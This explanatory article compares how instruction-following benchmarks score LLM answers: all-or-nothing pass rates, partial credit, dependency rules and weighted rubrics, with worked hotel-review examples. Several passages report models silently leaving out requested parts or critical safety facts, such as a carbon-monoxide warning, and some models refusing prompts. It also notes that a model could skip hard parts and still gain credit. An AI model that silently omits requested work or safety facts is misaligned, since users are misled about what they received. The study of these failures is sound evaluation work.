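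A single requirement can greatly lower the pass rate, as one of their coding rules shows. Claude 3.5 Sonnet kept its lines of code within the length limit 97% of the time when that was the only rule, but only 2% of the time when there were five others. By the upper bound above, its pass rate with all six rules could not exceed 2%. If it had followed the other five perfectly, its share satisfied would still have been 84%.

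The fall from 97% to 2% also shows that requirements can affect each other even when their failures are independent. Independence means that, among prompts with the same number of requirements, failing one barely changes the chance of failing another. Vasileva's weak correlations therefore count against strong links between particular pairs of requirements, but they cannot rule out that longer lists make every requirement harder to satisfy.

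Some pairs of instructions do conflict. Anand and Chattaraj (2026), in *Instruction Stacking Collapse*, tested every pair from a set of 22 instructions that a program can check. In one of their examples with eight instructions, GPT-5-mini wrote its answer as JSON, a strict data format, as requested, but failed four other instructions, including one for a section heading that JSON cannot contain. The answer scored 4 out of 8. One failure was enough for it to count as a fail in the pass rate, so the other three lowered only the share satisfied.

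Of the 231 pairs of instructions, 15 were logically impossible, such as writing at most 50 words and writing at least 150. Of the other 216, Claude Sonnet 4.6 failed 26 significantly more often than its rates on the separate instructions predicted, and 42 significantly less often. For example, instructions to cite named sources and to include a section to put them in were followed together more often than predicted.

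However, conflicts explain the overall decline poorly. Anand and Chattaraj emphasise them, but of the three models they tested, GPT-5-mini had the fewest significant conflicts and the steepest fall. As the number of instructions rose from one to 20, the share it met fell from 96% to 20%, compared with 96% to 60% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 96% to 43% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Anand and Chattaraj acknowledge in an appendix that accumulation explains GPT-5-mini's decline better than conflict does.

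These percentages are all shares satisfied. The pass rate for the longest prompts would have been zero, because Anand and Chattaraj combined the instructions at random without removing pairs that contradict each other. Avoiding all 15 of these pairs means leaving out at least four of the 22 instructions, so every prompt with 20 instructions contains a contradiction. The contradictions also limit the highest possible share satisfied to between 80% and 90%, depending on which two instructions are left out.

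### Why do the two scores rank models differently?

Since the pass rate depends on how failures cluster, two models with similar shares can have very different pass rates. Five of the models in Vasileva's benchmark, over prompts of all lengths, show the range:

| Model | Share satisfied (rank) | Pass rate (rank) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 56.6% (3rd) | 24.1% (5th) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 55.6% (4th) | 31.6% (4th) |
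| Llama 3.1 405B | 46.4% (6th) | 12.4% (12th) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 42.1% (11th) | 39.4% (3rd) |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 35.6% (12th) | 23.2% (6th) |

GPT-5.4 Pro met fewer constraints than Llama 3.1 405B but passed nearly twice as many prompts. One reason is that it refused about half of the satisfiable prompts it failed, while the Llama models almost never refused. A refusal fails most of the constraints in a prompt. Llama usually attempted the whole task and got something wrong, so its failures were spread over many more prompts.

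Gemini 3.1 Pro's jump from 11th to third has at least two causes that have little to do with its ability to combine constraints. The first is faulty formatting. The prompts told models to put tags around their answer so that the program could ignore any working. If the tags were missing, the program checked the entire response. Gemini used the tags properly only 47% of the time, and its stray working then caused it to fail many constraints at once. When the program received a clean answer, that answer often met every constraint. Vasileva calls the small gap between Gemini's two scores an artefact of this problem. Both scores would probably be higher with proper tags, so Gemini's true position is unclear.

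The second cause is that the share satisfied pools all the checks, while the pass rate counts each prompt once. By share satisfied, Gemini ranked between second and fifth on prompts with one to four constraints, but 11th on those with seven or more. Pooling gives more weight to prompts with many constraints, where Gemini did badly. The pass rate mainly reflects results on prompts with few constraints, because hardly any model passed the others.

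The benchmark's published totals allow a rough correction. If the share were averaged per prompt, Gemini's would be about 54% instead of 42%, which would put it around sixth, and Llama 3.1 405B's would be about 51%. The difference in clustering remains, since Gemini still passed 39% of prompts and Llama only 12%, but the change in Gemini's rank looks much smaller. Harada and colleagues compared models separately at each number of instructions and found that both scores produced a consistent ranking.

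The limit on response length can also change a model's rank. Vasileva allowed most models 4,096 tokens (pieces of text, often shorter than a word), including any reasoning, but gave Claude Opus 4.7 16,384 because it needed more tokens to reason. With the smaller limit, it would have ranked tenth instead of second. For DeepSeek V4 Pro, a larger limit alone moved the point at which the pass rate fell below 50% from three constraints to five. Some of the decline on long prompts therefore happens because models run out of tokens.

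### Long professional requests

ComplexConstraints, the benchmark by Mehta and colleagues with about 21 checklist items per request, uses tasks from ordinary professional work rather than artificial demands such as avoiding the letter "e". In one request, which has 33 checklist items, four members of a film crew have tested positive for COVID. The model has to write a memo to the crew, list the people who were exposed, revise the shooting schedule and draft a formal letter to the company that guarantees the film's completion. It must also keep the sick employees' names out of the memo and respect union rules on rest.

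In June 2026, Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest pass rate, at 40.4%, followed by GPT-5.5 at 38.7%. Five of the 18 models scored below 5%, including two that scored zero. Mehta and colleagues attribute the low scores to compounding, as in the product rule. If each request had 21 equally hard and independent items, Gemini 3.1 Pro's pass rate would correspond to a share satisfied of about 96%, and GPT-5.4's pass rate of 4.9% to about 87%. A difference of nine points in the share satisfied would therefore produce a difference of more than 35 points in the pass rate.

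These shares are only illustrative, because the leaderboard does not report any. The items are also dependent by design. Surge AI, the company behind the benchmark, notes in its announcement that an early error in a task with several steps corrupts everything that follows. A model that converts an expense at the wrong exchange rate may then misapply the spending cap and report the wrong total. Because such failures cluster, a model with a 40% pass rate could actually satisfy well below 96% of the items.

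Scores have since risen sharply. Surge AI's page for *DAYJOB* and its other benchmarks, which includes models released in November 2026, lists six models above 70% on ComplexConstraints, led by Gemini 4 Hydrogen at 73.7%. Under the same assumptions as before, its share satisfied would be about 98.5%, and the average number of missed items per request would have fallen from 0.9 to 0.3.

That comparison assumes that an answer must still meet every item to pass. The page does not restate this rule for ComplexConstraints, and Surge AI counts an attempt on its tax work benchmark as a pass if it meets at least 95% of the checklist. Nothing indicates that Surge AI has relaxed the rule for ComplexConstraints, but doing so would make a large difference. With 21 items, a 95% threshold allows one failure, so a model that meets each item 96% of the time would pass about 78% of requests instead of 40%.

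Surge AI sells expert-written data to AI developers and built a companion training set for this benchmark, so it benefits commercially when a test written by experts shows that leading models need improvement. This does not make the scores wrong, and the 75 requests and their checklists are public. But the company chose the tasks and the number of checklist items, and by the product rule, the number of items alone can make a pass rate look alarming.

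### Floors and ceilings

The pass rate stops being informative when requests are too long or too hard for the models. On requests with 12 constraints in Vasileva's benchmark, Llama 3.1 405B met 37% of the constraints and DeepSeek V4 Pro met 12%, but this threefold difference is largely invisible in the pass rates, which averaged 1.4%. The two models with pass rates of zero on ComplexConstraints could be equally bad, or one could routinely miss a single item per request while the other misses ten.

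When strong models satisfy nearly 100% of requirements, the remaining differences in the share satisfied look negligible, but on a request with 20 requirements they may determine whether the user gets a complete answer. When a request has only one or two requirements, both scores can be close to 100%. GPT-5.5 met 98.4% of Vasileva's constraints when each request contained only one, so a better model could score at most 1.6 percentage points higher on either measure.

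The share satisfied also rarely falls to zero, because some requirements are easy to meet by accident. An answer can avoid a forbidden word without doing anything else the user asked for. Vasileva included 444 prompts with contradictory constraints. As expected, no model passed any of them, yet the models met 28% of the constraints. On a benchmark with many prohibitions, a low share satisfied may represent almost no useful work.

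Neither score gives credit for a near miss on a single requirement. Vasileva calculated a third score that does, which would give about 0.96 to an answer with 48 words instead of 50. The two kinds of partial credit can differ widely. For the rule that no word may appear twice, the average closeness was 79%, but only 28% of answers obeyed it.

Finally, each request counts as a single pass or fail, however long its checklist, so a precise pass rate requires many requests. With 75 requests and one attempt at each, a pass rate of 40% has a standard error of nearly six points. The top seven models on the June leaderboard for ComplexConstraints were within seven points of each other, and their order could easily have been different with a different set of 75 requests.

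## What does each score do with a part that was left out?

When an answer leaves out a whole sub-request, as answer A leaves out the summary, the penalty depends heavily on the scoring method. All-or-nothing scoring fails the answer. Under partial credit, evaluators could reasonably give answer A anything from 50% to 87.5%, depending on how they word, count and group the checklist questions.

### How often do models leave out a sub-request?

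There is no good general figure for how often models leave out part of a request. Researchers who put several questions in one prompt agree that models sometimes skip one, but they mostly count omissions together with other errors, or count something smaller than a sub-request.

Hou and colleagues built Compound-QA, the benchmark of multi-part questions, in 2024. It has 1,500 requests of five types:

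- Factual statement: several largely independent questions of fact
- Cause and effect: why something happened and what followed from it
- Hypothetical analysis: what would happen, or what to do, in an imagined situation
- Comparison and selection: how some options differ and which to choose
- Evaluation and suggestion: how good something is and how to improve it

An LLM judge compares each answer with a reference answer on comprehensiveness (whether it addresses every sub-question), correctness and diversity (whether it varies its approach between sub-questions). The model's score is its win rate, the percentage of comparisons in which the judge considers the model's answer at least as good as the reference, averaged over the three criteria. An answer that skips a sub-question should lose on comprehensiveness but could still win on the other two criteria, so it might lose only a third of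 the credit.

Hou and colleagues found three typical errors in models' answers to compound questions. A model may omit a sub-question, blend its answers to two related sub-questions, or go off topic. They don't say how often each error occurs. The first two can overlap, since a blended answer may leave one question largely unanswered. They also found that models gave much shorter answers to compound questions than to the same questions asked one at a time.

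Pan, Pei and colleagues (2025), in *REST*, put several existing test problems into one prompt and told the model to answer them one by one. DeepSeek-R1, a leading model at the time, solved 82% of the problems from a 2024 mathematics competition when each prompt contained one problem, but only 52% when each contained two to five. On school arithmetic, its accuracy stayed at 96% with up to 12 problems per prompt.

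Pan and colleagues list question omission, such as answering only the first problem, as one of six causes of error. They say that omission and faulty reasoning were the main causes for DeepSeek-R1 and account for 42% of its loss in performance. But they also describe the other four causes as rare or absent, which would leave more than half of the loss unexplained. The 42% may instead be a share of all the problems, since 52% were correct and about 6% would remain for the rare causes. Either way, the 42% includes problems that the model attempted and got wrong, so it is not an omission rate.

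Their list of causes includes several ways a user can lose an answer. The model may skip a problem, solve it while reasoning but leave the solution out of its final answer, or run out of space, sometimes after repeating the same phrase. Pan and colleagues count only skipped problems as question omission, but the user gets no answer in any of these cases. Models did worst on problems later in the prompt, partly because weaker models used up much of their reasoning on the first one. They did better when the easier problems came first.

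Jaroslawicz, Whiting and colleagues (2025), in *How Many Instructions Can LLMs Follow at Once?*, counted omissions separately from modifications. They asked 20 models to write business reports that included between 10 and 500 specified words. A missing word was an omission, and a near miss, such as "strategic" for "strategy", was a modification. As the lists grew, most models' errors shifted towards omissions. With 500 specified words, Llama 4 Scout made 35 omissions for every modification.

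This ratio depends on what counts as a modification, which had to match at least the first 80% of the required word. Jaroslawicz and colleagues give "accountable" for "accountability" as an example, but "accountable" matches only the first nine of the required word's 14 letters, so it would count as an omission under the stated rule.

*Models got an order of magnitude better at following instructions*, from Arize, a company that sells tools for monitoring AI agents, describes a repeat of this test in May 2026. DeepSeek V4 Pro began to drop words when lists reached around 750 words, while GPT-5.5 included 99% of the words in lists of up to 5,000, apart from one dip. In 2025, the best model included only 68% of the words in a list of 500. However, fitting a word into a report takes much less work than writing a summary or a letter, so it's hard to infer from these results how often current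 models drop whole sub-requests.

Real conversations are more relevant to the question, but the available figures are broad. For *ShareChat*, Yan, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) collected 142,808 publicly shared conversations with five chatbots. They used a small model to list what each user wanted and classify the chatbot's handling of it as complete, partial or incomplete. The share classified as complete was 88% for Claude, 83% for ChatGPT, 77% for Gemini and 67% for Perplexity.

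The remaining 12% to 33% includes things that the chatbot did badly, so it is not an omission rate. The verdicts also cover whole conversations, in which a user may have asked for one thing at a time. The judge agreed with human verdicts only 87% of the time on whether the chatbot had met a need, so its errors could be as numerous as Claude's failures.

*UXBench Pro* (2026), a benchmark based on signs of user dissatisfaction, lists incomplete tasks among its three most common kinds of failure, along with long-windedness and misread intentions. Together these three cover 64% of its cases, compared with 7% for factual errors. But the incomplete-task category, too, can include tasks that the model only partly finished.

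### What an omission costs

Under all-or-nothing scoring, leaving out a summary lowers the score no more than including one comma in a text that should have none. Once an answer has failed, further omissions don't lower its score.

Under partial credit, a missing part lowers the score more when the evaluator wrote more questions about it. The hotel checklist has three questions about the summary, so A scores 5 out of 8, or 62.5%. If the evaluator had asked only whether there was a summary, A would score 5 out of 6, or 83%. If the evaluator had split the last question into one about the overall sentiment and one about the key points, A would score 5 out of 9, or 56%.

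The score also depends on how the questions are worded. "Is the summary two sentences long?" has no natural answer if there is no summary. Qin and colleagues count missing content as a "no", but an evaluator could instead ask, "If there is a summary, is it two sentences long?" Answer A, which has no summary, would then get a yes. If the question about the summary's content were reworded in the same way, A would lose only one question and tie with B at 7 out of 8.

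A third option is to mark both questions as not applicable and remove them. In general, suppose a checklist has m questions, of which k are about the missing part, and one of those k asks whether the part is there at all. If the answer meets every other requirement, it loses:

| Treatment of the other k − 1 questions | Loss | Loss for answer A | A's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count them as "no" | k/m | 3/8 | 62.5% |
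| Count them as "yes" | 1/m | 1/8 | 87.5% |
| Remove them | 1/(m − k + 1) | 1/6 | 83.3% |

If questions are removed, a model that omits part of a request would also reduce that request's weight in a pooled score such as DRFR. The hotel request would contribute six requirements to the total instead of eight.

### Requirements that an empty answer can meet

With the conditional wording, an answer can meet a requirement by leaving out the part it applies to. This is empty satisfaction, which logicians call vacuous truth. "If there is a summary, it has two sentences" is true when there is no summary, and "every review is one sentence long" is true when there are no reviews.

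Suppose an evaluator made all the hotel questions conditional except the two that ask whether there are reviews and whether there is a summary. A blank answer would fail those two and pass the other six, for a score of 75%. An answer that included both but failed three of the conditional questions would score 62.5%.

Programs that check answers can make the same mistake. In Python, for example, the standard function for testing whether every item in a list meets a condition returns "true" for an empty list. A program that uses it to check the length of each review will therefore pass an answer with no reviews, unless it also checks that the answer contains any.

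Leaving a part out makes prohibitions on it especially easy to meet. Suppose the user had also asked for a summary with no prices, no customer numbers and no exclamation marks. If the evaluator checked only for the forbidden items, answer A would meet all three new requirements, and its score would rise from 5 out of 8 to 8 out of 11, or 73%. Upper limits on length cause the same problem.

But not every case of empty satisfaction is a failure. If a user writes "if you mention prices, give them in euros", an answer without prices is acceptable because the user never asked for any. The summary is different because the user asked for it. A sensible rule is to give credit for a condition on a missing part only if the request made that part optional.

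### ComplexBench's dependency rule

One remedy is to withhold credit for a requirement if the answer failed something that the requirement depends on. *Benchmarking Complex Instruction-Following with Multiple Constraints Composition* introduced such a rule with ComplexBench, a benchmark of 1,150 requests. The rule relies on how the parts of a request fit together. Besides requirements joined by "and" and chains of tasks, the benchmark has selections, in which the model must choose between branches according to a condition and then follow the instructions in the correct branch. A request can also nest these structures, for example by putting a chain inside one branch of a selection. The evaluator first judges each question separately and then adjusts the verdicts:

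r′ᵢⱼ = rᵢⱼ × (the product of rᵢₚ for every question p that question j depends on)

A question's adjusted verdict is 0 if any of its prerequisites scored 0. In a chain, all the questions about one task depend on those about the task before it. In a selection, all the questions about a branch depend on whether the model chose the correct branch. The final score is the DRFR, calculated from the adjusted verdicts.

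One example request in the benchmark asks for an introduction to a painting, in English if the painting contains an animal and in Chinese otherwise. The painting is the Mona Lisa, which has no animal in it, so the answer should be in Chinese. Suppose the Chinese branch also sets a limit of 100 words and forbids any mention of the painting's value. An 80-word English answer that doesn't mention the value would meet two of the three requirements by accident. Under the dependency rule, it gets no credit for either because it followed the wrong branch.

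A model could still choose the right branch by luck, for instance by always answering in Chinese. The ComplexBench team therefore grouped requests that differed only in the condition, such as one about the Mona Lisa and one about a painting of a galloping horse. They counted a group as correct only if the model met every requirement in all its requests. With nested selections, GPT-4 got 14.9% of the groups correct.

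The rule is less convincing for chains. Another example asks for the year the Mona Lisa was created, then the background to its creation, and finally a summary of its impact. If there is one question for each task and failures carry on down the chain, the cost of an omission depends on its position:

| Part left out | Score without the rule | Score with the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Year | 2 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
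| Background | 2 of 3 | 1 of 3 |
| Impact | 2 of 3 | 2 of 3 |

Giving an answer no credit for a missing first step is reasonable if the later steps depend on it, but readers can understand the painting's background and impact without knowing the year.

The hotel request is also a chain. Under the rule as written, answer B's one long review makes it fail all three questions about its summary too, even though the summary is good, so its score falls from 7 out of 8 to 4 out of 8. Answer A has no failures in the first task and still scores 5 out of 8. The rule therefore ranks the answer without a summary above the one with a long review.

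The chain rule doesn't prevent empty satisfaction here either, because it makes the questions about the summary's length and content depend on the reviews but not on whether there is a summary. If those two questions were conditional, A would still score 7 out of 8.

An evaluator can fix both problems without changing the formula by choosing narrower dependencies. If the questions about the summary's length and content depend only on whether there is a summary, A scores 5 out of 8 with either wording, and B still scores 7 out of 8. How much A loses still depends on the number of questions about the summary.

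Some evidence suggests that a dependency rule brings scores closer to human judgement. In the ComplexBench study, people compared 500 pairs of answers and said which was better or whether they were equal. Scores that used the rule agreed with them on 61.4% of the pairs, scores without it on 57.4%, and an LLM judge's overall ratings from 1 to 10 on 51.2%. The rule's gain was modest, a net 20 pairs, and the experiment did not separate omissions from other failures or compare different ways of setting the dependencies.

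The rule also makes it harder to compare types of request. GPT-4 scored 88% on "and" requests but about 77% on both chains and selections. The ComplexBench team took such drops as a sign that complex structures are harder for models, but some of the gap must come from the rule, which can lower scores only where one part depends on another. Li and colleagues found that models told to reason step by step often focused on content and neglected simple conditions such as word limits. Under the rule, one such lapse in the first task of a chain removes the credit for everything that follows.

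### One verdict for each sub-request

The evaluator can avoid counting questions by giving each sub-request a single verdict. Pan and colleagues score their mathematics prompts this way, marking each problem right or wrong, so a response that omits one of five problems always loses a fifth of the available points. For the hotel request, A and B both score 1 out of 2, because A meets all the requirements for the reviews and none for the summary, while B fails on the reviews and succeeds on the summary.

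This method is strict about small faults, since one long review cancels the credit for all ten. A less strict version calculates the share satisfied within each sub-request, then averages the shares. Answer A gets 5 out of 5 for the reviews and 0 out of 3 for the summary, for an average of 50%. Answer B gets 4 out of 5 and 3 out of 3, for an average of 90%.

| Scoring method | Answer A (no summary) | Answer B (one review too long) |
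|---|---|---|
| All-or-nothing | Fail | Fail |
| Share satisfied, missing content counts as "no" | 62.5% | 87.5% |
| Share satisfied, conditional wording | 87.5% | 87.5% |
| Share satisfied, questions that don't apply removed | 83.3% | 87.5% |
| ComplexBench's chain rule | 62.5% | 50% |
| Share of sub-requests fully met | 50% | 50% |
| Average of the shares within each sub-request | 50% | 90% |

With either version of scoring by sub-request, A loses exactly half of the credit, however many questions there are about the summary. But the evaluator has to decide what counts as a sub-request. If each of the ten reviews counted separately, A and B would each have fully met 10 of 11 sub-requests, or 91%. Treating the reviews as a single sub-request gives the two-sentence summary as much weight as all ten reviews, whether or not anyone intended that.

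### Silent and admitted omissions

Suppose answer A ended with a note that it had left out the summary. None of the scores in the table would change, but the user would know the summary was missing and could ask for it. In a short answer, the user would probably notice the gap even without the note. The gap is easier to miss in an answer to a long professional request with several documents, or when software passes the answer on without anyone reading it.

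Models sometimes admit to omissions. In Arize's test, GPT-5.5 occasionally explained that it could not produce the full report within the practical limits of a response, and Arize counted these cases as failures. *Beyond Facts* (2025), a study of answers that ignore part of a query, found that models often acknowledged that their answer might not fully satisfy the query, then gave an incorrect answer anyway. That finding comes from reading examples, so there is no measured rate.

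*Remembered as Brief* (Cahyono, 2026) measured silent and admitted omissions separately, but for critical facts that the user had not asked for, such as safety warnings. The study covers 100 everyday decisions for which an assistant should mention such facts. In one case, a user with an attached garage asked where to put a generator out of the rain. One model answered "Under an eave or awning" and left out the danger of carbon monoxide.

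Cahyono reports two rates. The missing rate is the share of answers that leave out at least one critical fact, and the silent omission rate is the share that do so without indicating the omission. Two LLM judges mark each fact as present, vague or absent. A fact counts as missing only if both judges mark it absent, and an omission counts as silent only if neither detects any sign in the answer that something was left out.

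When the assistant had a saved note that the user preferred short, simple answers, all five models left out critical facts more often, and 78% to 96% of the answers with a missing fact gave no sign of it. In another test, the saved notes described an anxious user who liked brief answers, and the user also asked the assistant to keep it simple. Cahyono added an instruction never to leave out important information when simplifying, and to say so if the answer omitted any details. For Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, this lowered the silent omission rate from 54% to 5%, but the missing rate only from 68% to 58%.

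The instruction mostly made the model disclose what it left out, and reduced the missing content only slightly. A developer who looked only at silent omissions would therefore think that the instruction had almost solved the problem. Having the model first list the essential points, without considering the user's preferences, restored more of the content than the instruction did in four of the five models.

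The same approach would work for compound requests. For each sub-request, the evaluator would record whether the answer addressed it, openly left it out or silently left it out. This gives two figures to report next to the usual scores:

- omission rate = sub-requests not addressed / all sub-requests
- silent omission rate = sub-requests not addressed and not mentioned as missing / all sub-requests

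For answer A, both rates are 50%. If answer A included the added note, its omission rate would still be 50%, but its silent omission rate would be zero. For answer B, both rates are zero. Neither rate depends on how many questions the evaluator wrote about the summary. Cahyono's rates instead count answers with at least one omission. This is all-or-nothing averaging and will give higher rates for long requests, so a benchmark should specify which kind of rate it uses.

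A separate count of skipped parts would also help developers find the cause of a low score. Suppose two models each satisfy 75% of the requirements. One skips a quarter of the sub-requests and does the rest perfectly, while the other attempts everything but breaks a quarter of the conditions. Prompting each model to check that it has covered every part might help the first considerably but would probably do little for the second.

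An admitted omission should still count as an omission, because otherwise a model could skip the hard parts of a request and get credit for saying so. Exceptions include a request to summarize a file the user forgot to attach, where the best available answer is to say that the file is missing. The evaluator also needs a rule for token attempts, such as one vague sentence in place of a summary. Cahyono's middle category of "vague" helps with these, but the verdicts are not always easy. Even with a list of the exact facts to look for, the two judges agreed on only 82% of them.

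## How can a score reflect that some parts matter more than others?

The simplest partial-credit score counts every requirement equally, which is itself a judgement that they all matter equally. On the hotel checklist, each question is worth an eighth of the credit, so the "CUSTOMER" labels count as much as having a summary at all.

Under all-or-nothing scoring, an answer fails if it misses any requirement. An answer with one missing label fails just as an answer with no summary does, and giving the summary more weight would change nothing. This suits tasks in which a single failure could do serious harm. *InclusionMed* (2026), an evaluation of AI for health care, uses the PhysicianBench benchmark, which counts a case as passed only if the model passes every checkpoint. But most people would still see some value in ten good reviews and a good summary with one label missing.

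Equal weights can also put a bad answer ahead of a good one. Yang, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Criteria Matter*, give the example of a user who asks for the capital of France. One answer names Paris. The other is wrong but has a heading and a friendly closing, and it scores higher because it meets more of the minor requirements. In their second example, a less informative answer wins because three overlapping checklist items all reward the same recommendation.

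A weight is a number that says how much one requirement counts. If wⱼ is the weight of requirement j, and rⱼ is 1 if the answer meets it and 0 if not, then:

weighted share = Σⱼ wⱼrⱼ / Σⱼ wⱼ

Suppose the evaluator decides that the key questions about the hotel request are whether there are reviews (question 1) and whether there is a summary (question 6). Each gets a weight of 5, and the other six questions get a weight of 1, for a total of 16. Answer A, which has no summary, meets question 1 and four minor questions, so it scores 9/16, or 56%. Answer B, which has one long review, loses one point and scores 15/16, or 94%. With equal weights, A scored 62.5% and B scored 87.5%.

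The gap has widened, but A still gets more than half of the credit. Even if the evaluator raised the weight of the two key questions from 5 to 500, A's score would fall only to about 50%, because A meets one of them in full. Weights therefore limit compensation (making up for a failed requirement by meeting others) but don't rule it out.

The order of two answers depends only on the requirements on which they differ. A fails questions 6, 7 and 8, while B fails question 3, so A ranks higher only if question 3 has more weight than the other three combined. If one answer meets every requirement that another meets and at least one more, it ranks higher under any set of positive weights.

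### Weights set by people

The best-known weights set by people come from HealthBench, OpenAI's benchmark of 5,000 health conversations. Physicians wrote a checklist for each conversation and gave each item, or criterion, between −10 and 10 points, but never zero. Positive points reward something a good answer should do, and negative points penalise a fault. *Safety-Preserving Medical LLM Fine-Tuning via Bilevel Data Selection* (2026) describes the calculation for conversation i:

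scoreᵢ = Σⱼ wᵢⱼzᵢⱼ / (the sum of the positive wᵢⱼ)

Here zᵢⱼ is 1 if the criterion describes the answer and 0 if it does not. For a negative criterion, a 1 means the fault is present. The denominator leaves out the negative points, so a perfect answer scores 100%, and a bad one can score below zero. The overall score is the average over all conversations, and a negative average is set to zero. Each conversation counts equally, however many criteria it has, as in CFBench's partial-credit score.

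Ravichandran, Kumar and colleagues (2025) work through an example in *OpenAI's HealthBench in Action* using DR. INFO, a medical assistant made by their company, Synduct. A clinician who is unsure what to do describes a haemophilia patient with a bleeding joint and blood pressure that is still falling after treatment. The assistant's answer covers treatment but never tells the clinician to call for help.

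| Criterion | Points available | True of the answer? | Points received |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tells the user to call for help in the first one or two sentences | +10 | No | 0 |
| Fails to direct the user to call emergency help | −10 | Yes | −10 |
| Mentions fluid resuscitation | +7 | Yes | +7 |
| Recommends factor replacement and gives a specific dose | +8 | No | 0 |

The answer scores −3 out of a possible 25 points, or −12%. Because it never says to call for help, it misses the 10 points for opening with that instruction and also incurs the penalty for omitting it. If it had opened with the instruction, it would have scored 17/25, or 68%. If it had included the instruction further down, it would have avoided the penalty without earning the 10 points, and scored 7/25, or 28%. The two criteria together therefore distinguish between giving the advice early, giving it late and not giving it at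 all.

A similar omission can lower the score much less under another checklist. In a second example, a patient with drug-resistant tuberculosis is getting worse and losing oxygen, and the answer again lacks an emergency referral. That checklist has only two criteria, worth 5 points each, and no penalty, so the answer scores 50%. Expert weights are only as consistent as the experts who assign them. Here, the large difference in scores comes mainly from whether someone also wrote a negative criterion.

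Negative points do stop answer A from gaining credit for avoiding three forbidden items in a summary it never wrote. A scores 8/11 if each item avoided earns a point, but stays at 5/8 if each item included loses a point instead. A blank answer scores zero if every penalty is for something an answer might wrongly include.

However, the choice between a reward and a penalty then affects the score. *PRBench* (2025), a benchmark of professional reasoning that adopts HealthBench's scheme, points out that an evaluator can word the same criterion as the presence of a problem or as its absence. Turning positive criteria into negative ones lowers average scores even if the answers stay the same. *PRBench* therefore also proposes a score that takes account of the lowest possible result for each request. The usual way to do this is:

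adjusted score = (points − lowest possible points) / (highest possible points − lowest possible points)

For the haemophilia answer, this gives (−3 + 10) / (25 + 10), or 20%. The adjustment makes scores less sensitive to wording and easier to compare between checklists with different penalties. But it does this by giving an answer credit for faults it doesn't have, which brings back empty satisfaction. With three penalties for forbidden content on its checklist, Answer A would again score (5 + 3) / (8 + 3), or 8/11.

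Papers also differ in how they treat negative scores. *Safety-Preserving Medical LLM Fine-Tuning via Bilevel Data Selection* raises only the final average to zero if it is negative, and *InclusionMed* reports the same practice for a related benchmark, HealthBench Professional. Ravichandran and colleagues instead raise each negative answer score to zero before averaging. For two answers that score −12% and 68%, the first method gives an average of 28% and the second gives 34%. Ravichandran and colleagues report 68% for their product on HealthBench's hardest 1,000 conversations, against a published 46% for GPT-5. If the two figures were calculated by different methods, part of that lead comes from the difference in method.

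Some expert weights involve no penalties. In *LIFESEARCH*, Wang, Jin and colleagues (2026) had annotators weight 4,014 requirements for 203 research tasks from everyday life and work. Each weight is between 0 and 1, in steps of 0.1, and the score is the weighted share of requirements met, averaged over tasks. The annotators also labelled each requirement "must have" or "nice to have". The LLM judge sees these labels, but the calculation uses only the weights.

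An agent can therefore fail a "must have" requirement and make up the lost weight on other requirements. GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest score, 63.4%, so its reports missed 36.6% of the weight in an average task. The same score could result from failing mostly essential requirements or mostly optional ones. The requirements are already labeled, so the benchmark could also report how often an agent meets every "must have".

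### Weights set by models

Expert weights are expensive. LIFESEARCH took more than 4,500 hours of human annotation, although most of that presumably went into writing and checking the requirements. A cheaper option is to show a model the request and the whole checklist, and ask it to give each item a weight. Yang and colleagues call this direct weighting. They argue that models are unreliable at judging so many items at once, and propose a method that asks for one comparison at a time. They call it Importance-Aware Criteria Weighting (ICW), and it works as follows:

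1. A model reads the user's request, the full checklist and two items from it. It decides which item should carry more weight, or that neither should, and gives a short reason. It doesn't see any answers to the request.
2. The model makes the same comparison with the two items in the opposite order, because the order can influence its choice. One item counts as more important only if the model chooses it both times.
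3. The results for all pairs go into a table, the comparison matrix. If item i is more important than item j, the entry aᵢⱼ is a fixed number α, such as 2, and the entry aⱼᵢ is 1/α. If neither item wins, both entries are 1.
4. The method calculates the weights that best fit the matrix as a whole.
5. It checks how far the comparisons contradict each other. If they do so too much, the model repeats all of them with its earlier decisions and reasons in view. The new matrix replaces the old one only if it is more consistent.

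For the hotel request, suppose the model rates questions 1 and 6 as more important than each of the other six, and rates the questions as otherwise equal. With α set to 5, questions 1 and 6 each get five times the weight of any other question. These are the weights from the earlier example, so A scores 9/16 and B scores 15/16.

Usually no set of weights fits every comparison exactly. Suppose there are only three items, and α is 2. The model considers the existence of the summary more important than the number of reviews, and both more important than the labels:

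| | Summary exists | Ten reviews | Labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summary exists | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Ten reviews | 1/2 | 1 | 2 |
| Labels | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 |

If the summary is worth twice as much as the number of reviews, which is worth twice as much as the labels, then the summary should be worth four times as much as the labels. But the matrix has a 2 there, because the method records only which item won and never by how much. ICW resolves this with the principal eigenvector, which is the set of weights w that solves:

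Aw = λw

A is the matrix, and λ is the largest number for which a solution exists. Each item's weight is proportional to the sum of its row entries, each multiplied by the weight of the item in that column. An item therefore gains more weight from beating an important item than from beating a minor one. The weights here are 49%, 31% and 20%. They keep the model's order, and Yang and colleagues prove that the weights always do so if the comparisons contain no contradiction, such as a cycle in which each item beats the next.

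The value of λ also measures consistency. For a matrix with K items, λ is exactly K if some set of weights fits every comparison, and larger if none does. The consistency index is:

CI = (λ − K) / (K − 1)

In the example, λ is about 3.05 and the index is 0.027. If the model instead ranks the summary above the number of reviews, the number of reviews above the labels, and the labels above the summary, the ranking is circular. All three weights are then equal, λ is 3.5 and the index is 0.25, about nine times as high. ICW divides the index by its average for random matrices of the same size to get the consistency ratio. If the ratio is above a chosen threshold, the model repeats its comparisons.

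The method takes K(K − 1) calls to the model, which is 56 for the hotel checklist, or 112 with a second round. In Yang and colleagues' tests with GPT-4.1, it averaged between 40,000 and 186,000 input tokens per request. A benchmark needs to make these calls only once per request, because the same weights apply to every answer.

### Do model-set weights improve scores?

Yang and colleagues tested ICW on six sets of answer pairs in which one answer is known to be better. For each pair, they checked whether the better answer had the higher weighted share, counting a tie as half correct. All methods used the same checklists and verdicts, so only the weights differed.

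| Test set | Equal weights | Direct weights | ICW |
|---|---|---|---|
| RubricBench | 0.771 | 0.778 | 0.795 |
| ResearchQA | 0.583 | 0.589 | 0.612 |
| JudgeBench | 0.762 | 0.770 | 0.783 |
| RM-Bench (Chat) | 0.740 | 0.731 | 0.769 |
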